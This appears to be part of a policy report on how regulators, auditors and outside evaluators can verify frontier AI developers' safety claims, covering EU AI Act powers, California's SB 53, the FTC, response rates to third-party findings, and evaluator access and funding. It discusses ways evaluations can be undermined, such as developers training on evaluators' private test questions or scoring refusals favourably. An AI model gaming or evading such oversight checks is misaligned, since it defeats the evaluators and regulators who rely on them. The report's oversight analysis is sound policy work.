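In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. The board committees may be the most useful part, because board members can be independent of the managers who want to release a model. A committee that reads only management's reports will have trouble noticing what they leave out, so committees should also be able to ask for the underlying test records.

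### What regulators can demand

The EU has the strongest powers to check links. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. As Martino Lena explains, the office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

Together, these articles cover most of a trace. The Office could ask OpenAI for the file that justifies a model's remaining risks, then test the model if the file wasn't convincing. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Corrective measures can include withdrawing the model from the market. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

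Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still make many of the judgements that determine a result. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in tests of what it could do, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. To see how much this matters, suppose M-7, the invented model from the earlier examples, receives 100 dangerous tasks, solves 40, fails 30 and refuses 30:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
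|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% |
| Leave out | 57% |
| Count as successes | 70% |

OpenAI's choice is the cautious one because it avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability. But if the threshold were 60%, this choice alone would determine whether M-7 had crossed it. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such choices. Developers could still choose freely, but would have to state what they chose and why. A trace record could hold that statement in one extra field.

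California has fewer means of checking. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies this large. A developer can violate the law by not following its own framework or by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Whether it has done so can then depend heavily on the framework's wording, as the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI shows.

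FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains that a developer's transparency report must state the role of any third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law as vague on accountability, partly because it requires neither independent audits nor traceability. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without required verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because an official who sees only published documents can notice a missing report much more easily than one that misdescribes a test.

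Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California's legislature has also passed SB 813, which would certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could help with the problem Desai describes, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to hire a certified verifier.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without a law specifically about AI, so a company's public safety statements may become evidence against it. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. With those documents, investigators could trace a public claim to the internal test results behind it, which outsiders usually can't do. The FTC's power is best suited to specific claims, because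 a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to prove false.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

A check is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that anyone does. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

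Most of the findings weren't suitable for tracing to a response. The researchers kept 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and could count as a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

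The 86% would include flaws that a company corrected quietly, or announced correcting without crediting the evaluators, so companies may have ignored fewer problems than the figure suggests. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, because a detailed description of a new safeguard can help people get around it. But even if companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant findings.

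The study measures one gap well, the missing trace link between a finding and the decision it led to. Car projects have to record this link when a reported problem leads to a change request. An AI developer could give each outside finding an identifier and, within 60 days, publish one of four answers: corrected, correction planned, risk accepted, or finding disputed. It could do this while keeping the technical details private. The Belfer researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, remediation and follow-up, based on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

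The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published its guide to implementing SB 53 in the same month. In it, Ziosi and colleagues describe a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Belfer figures are a good reason to add a duty to respond, because better evaluators could otherwise produce more findings that nobody visibly acts on.

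### Public links, auditors' links and tests of the model

Secrecy is often given as a reason for not showing the links, but it applies to some of them much more than others. The fields of the sample trace record for M-7 could be divided like this:

| Who can check | What they can check | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Which commitment and version applies, which evaluation the developer ran, when, what it decided and who is responsible | A published table |
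| An auditor | Whether the full results, logs and pass criterion support the published entry | Confidential files and interviews |
| An evaluator with access to the model | Whether the result is repeatable, whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the safeguards work | The exact model snapshot, with safeguards on and off |

A developer could publish everything in the first row without revealing how to make a pathogen or how it trained the model. The existence of an evaluation may occasionally be sensitive, for instance if it concerns an unreleased model, in which case the developer can publish the entry later.

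A developer can keep its pass criterion secret and still give outsiders some assurance that it didn't change the criterion after the test. On 1 May, for example, the developer writes the criterion in a file, adds a long string of random characters and publishes the file's hash. After the test, an auditor calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file hasn't changed since May. Without the random characters, someone could discover the criterion by hashing "below 90%", "below 80%" and so on until one matched. The method doesn't show that the criterion was sensible. A dishonest developer could also prepare several files with different criteria, so the auditor needs to see every file that the developer hashed for that evaluation.

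An auditor can learn a lot from a random sample of trace records. Suppose a risk report comes with 120 records and 12 of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only one record is wrong, the chance is 17%. A random sample will therefore probably reveal general carelessness but miss a single crucial error, so the auditor should also read every record in which a result came close to a threshold. The auditor has to choose the sample, since the developer would know which records to avoid.

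Some problems are visible only to someone who can use the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises were supposed to be offline, but the machines were online. An auditor who compared the exercise files with the published results would still have found that the two agreed.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) recommends examining both a system's outcomes and the processes behind them. The paper calls this "assurance" and uses "audit" for an examination of outcomes alone. ISO 26262 uses "audit" for the check on processes, so a car engineer and an AI researcher can mean nearly opposite things by the word. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried their method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and found specific problems in both. Both tools have a far narrower range of uses than a frontier model.

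### Confidentiality and security

Giving reviewers more access can help them find more, but it also increases how much they could leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

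Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access to their models. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of models and their use as weapons among the dangers, and offers a matrix for matching the type of access to the risk. An evaluator who can query a model without its biology filter needs better security than one who only reads a table of scores. Neither usually needs a copy of the weights, because evaluators can run tests on the developer's machines.

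That arrangement sends the evaluator's private test questions through the developer's computers. If the developer kept the questions, it could train its next model on them, and high scores on a safety test would then be weak evidence of safety. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating proprietary systems, therefore argues that effective outside evaluation needs privacy for both the developer and the evaluator.

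Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing any review. Car makers and suppliers also have trade secrets, which they protect with non-disclosure agreements and restricted reports. The assessor sees the evidence, the sponsor sees the findings and the public sees neither. For AI, the public has a stronger claim to know the outcome, since it bears much of the risk and has no contract with the developer. A short public statement of what the reviewer examined, could not examine and concluded would reveal very little to a competitor.

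### Cost and the shortage of reviewers

Reading records costs much less than testing a model. At an hour each, the sample of 20 records would take an auditor half a working week. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. OpenAI can afford that, but most non-profit evaluators can't. It makes sense to check documents routinely and save the expensive tests for results near a threshold, serious incidents and inconsistent records.

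Money won't quickly produce enough qualified people. Kim and colleagues say the training and accreditation of AI auditors are still in their early stages. Desai thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Few people can do both, so a mixed team is more realistic. An Automotive SPICE assessment of machine learning similarly needs somebody who knows the technology.

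Developers and governments also compete for the same experts. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a reviewer who may want a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. A waiting period between reviewing a company and joining it would help, but it would also shrink an already small group of reviewers.

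### The developer who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. The developers did 68% themselves, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside evaluators keep appearing, and some receive funding from the developers they help evaluate.

Even a respected evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating. According to Stan, OpenAI paid for the credits that METR used in its inquiry. This gives OpenAI less influence than paying METR's salaries would, but a company could still restrict an inquiry by limiting the credits. The evaluator should disclose such support and agree with the company on a sufficient amount of credits before starting.

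A review can still be useful when the developer pays for it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under rules about independence and professional standards that AI evaluators mostly lack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A favourable report with a narrow scope could do this by giving a company something to cite after an accident.

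The automotive practice most worth copying may be letting customers sponsor assessments. A bank or hospital group that spends heavily on a model could make an assessment a condition of the contract, choose the assessors and receive the full report. But customers would probably care more about reliability and data protection than about biological weapons, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A public body is the more natural sponsor for assessments of catastrophic risks. It could charge developers a fee and assign the assessors, so that assessors wouldn't risk losing their next contract by reporting bad news.
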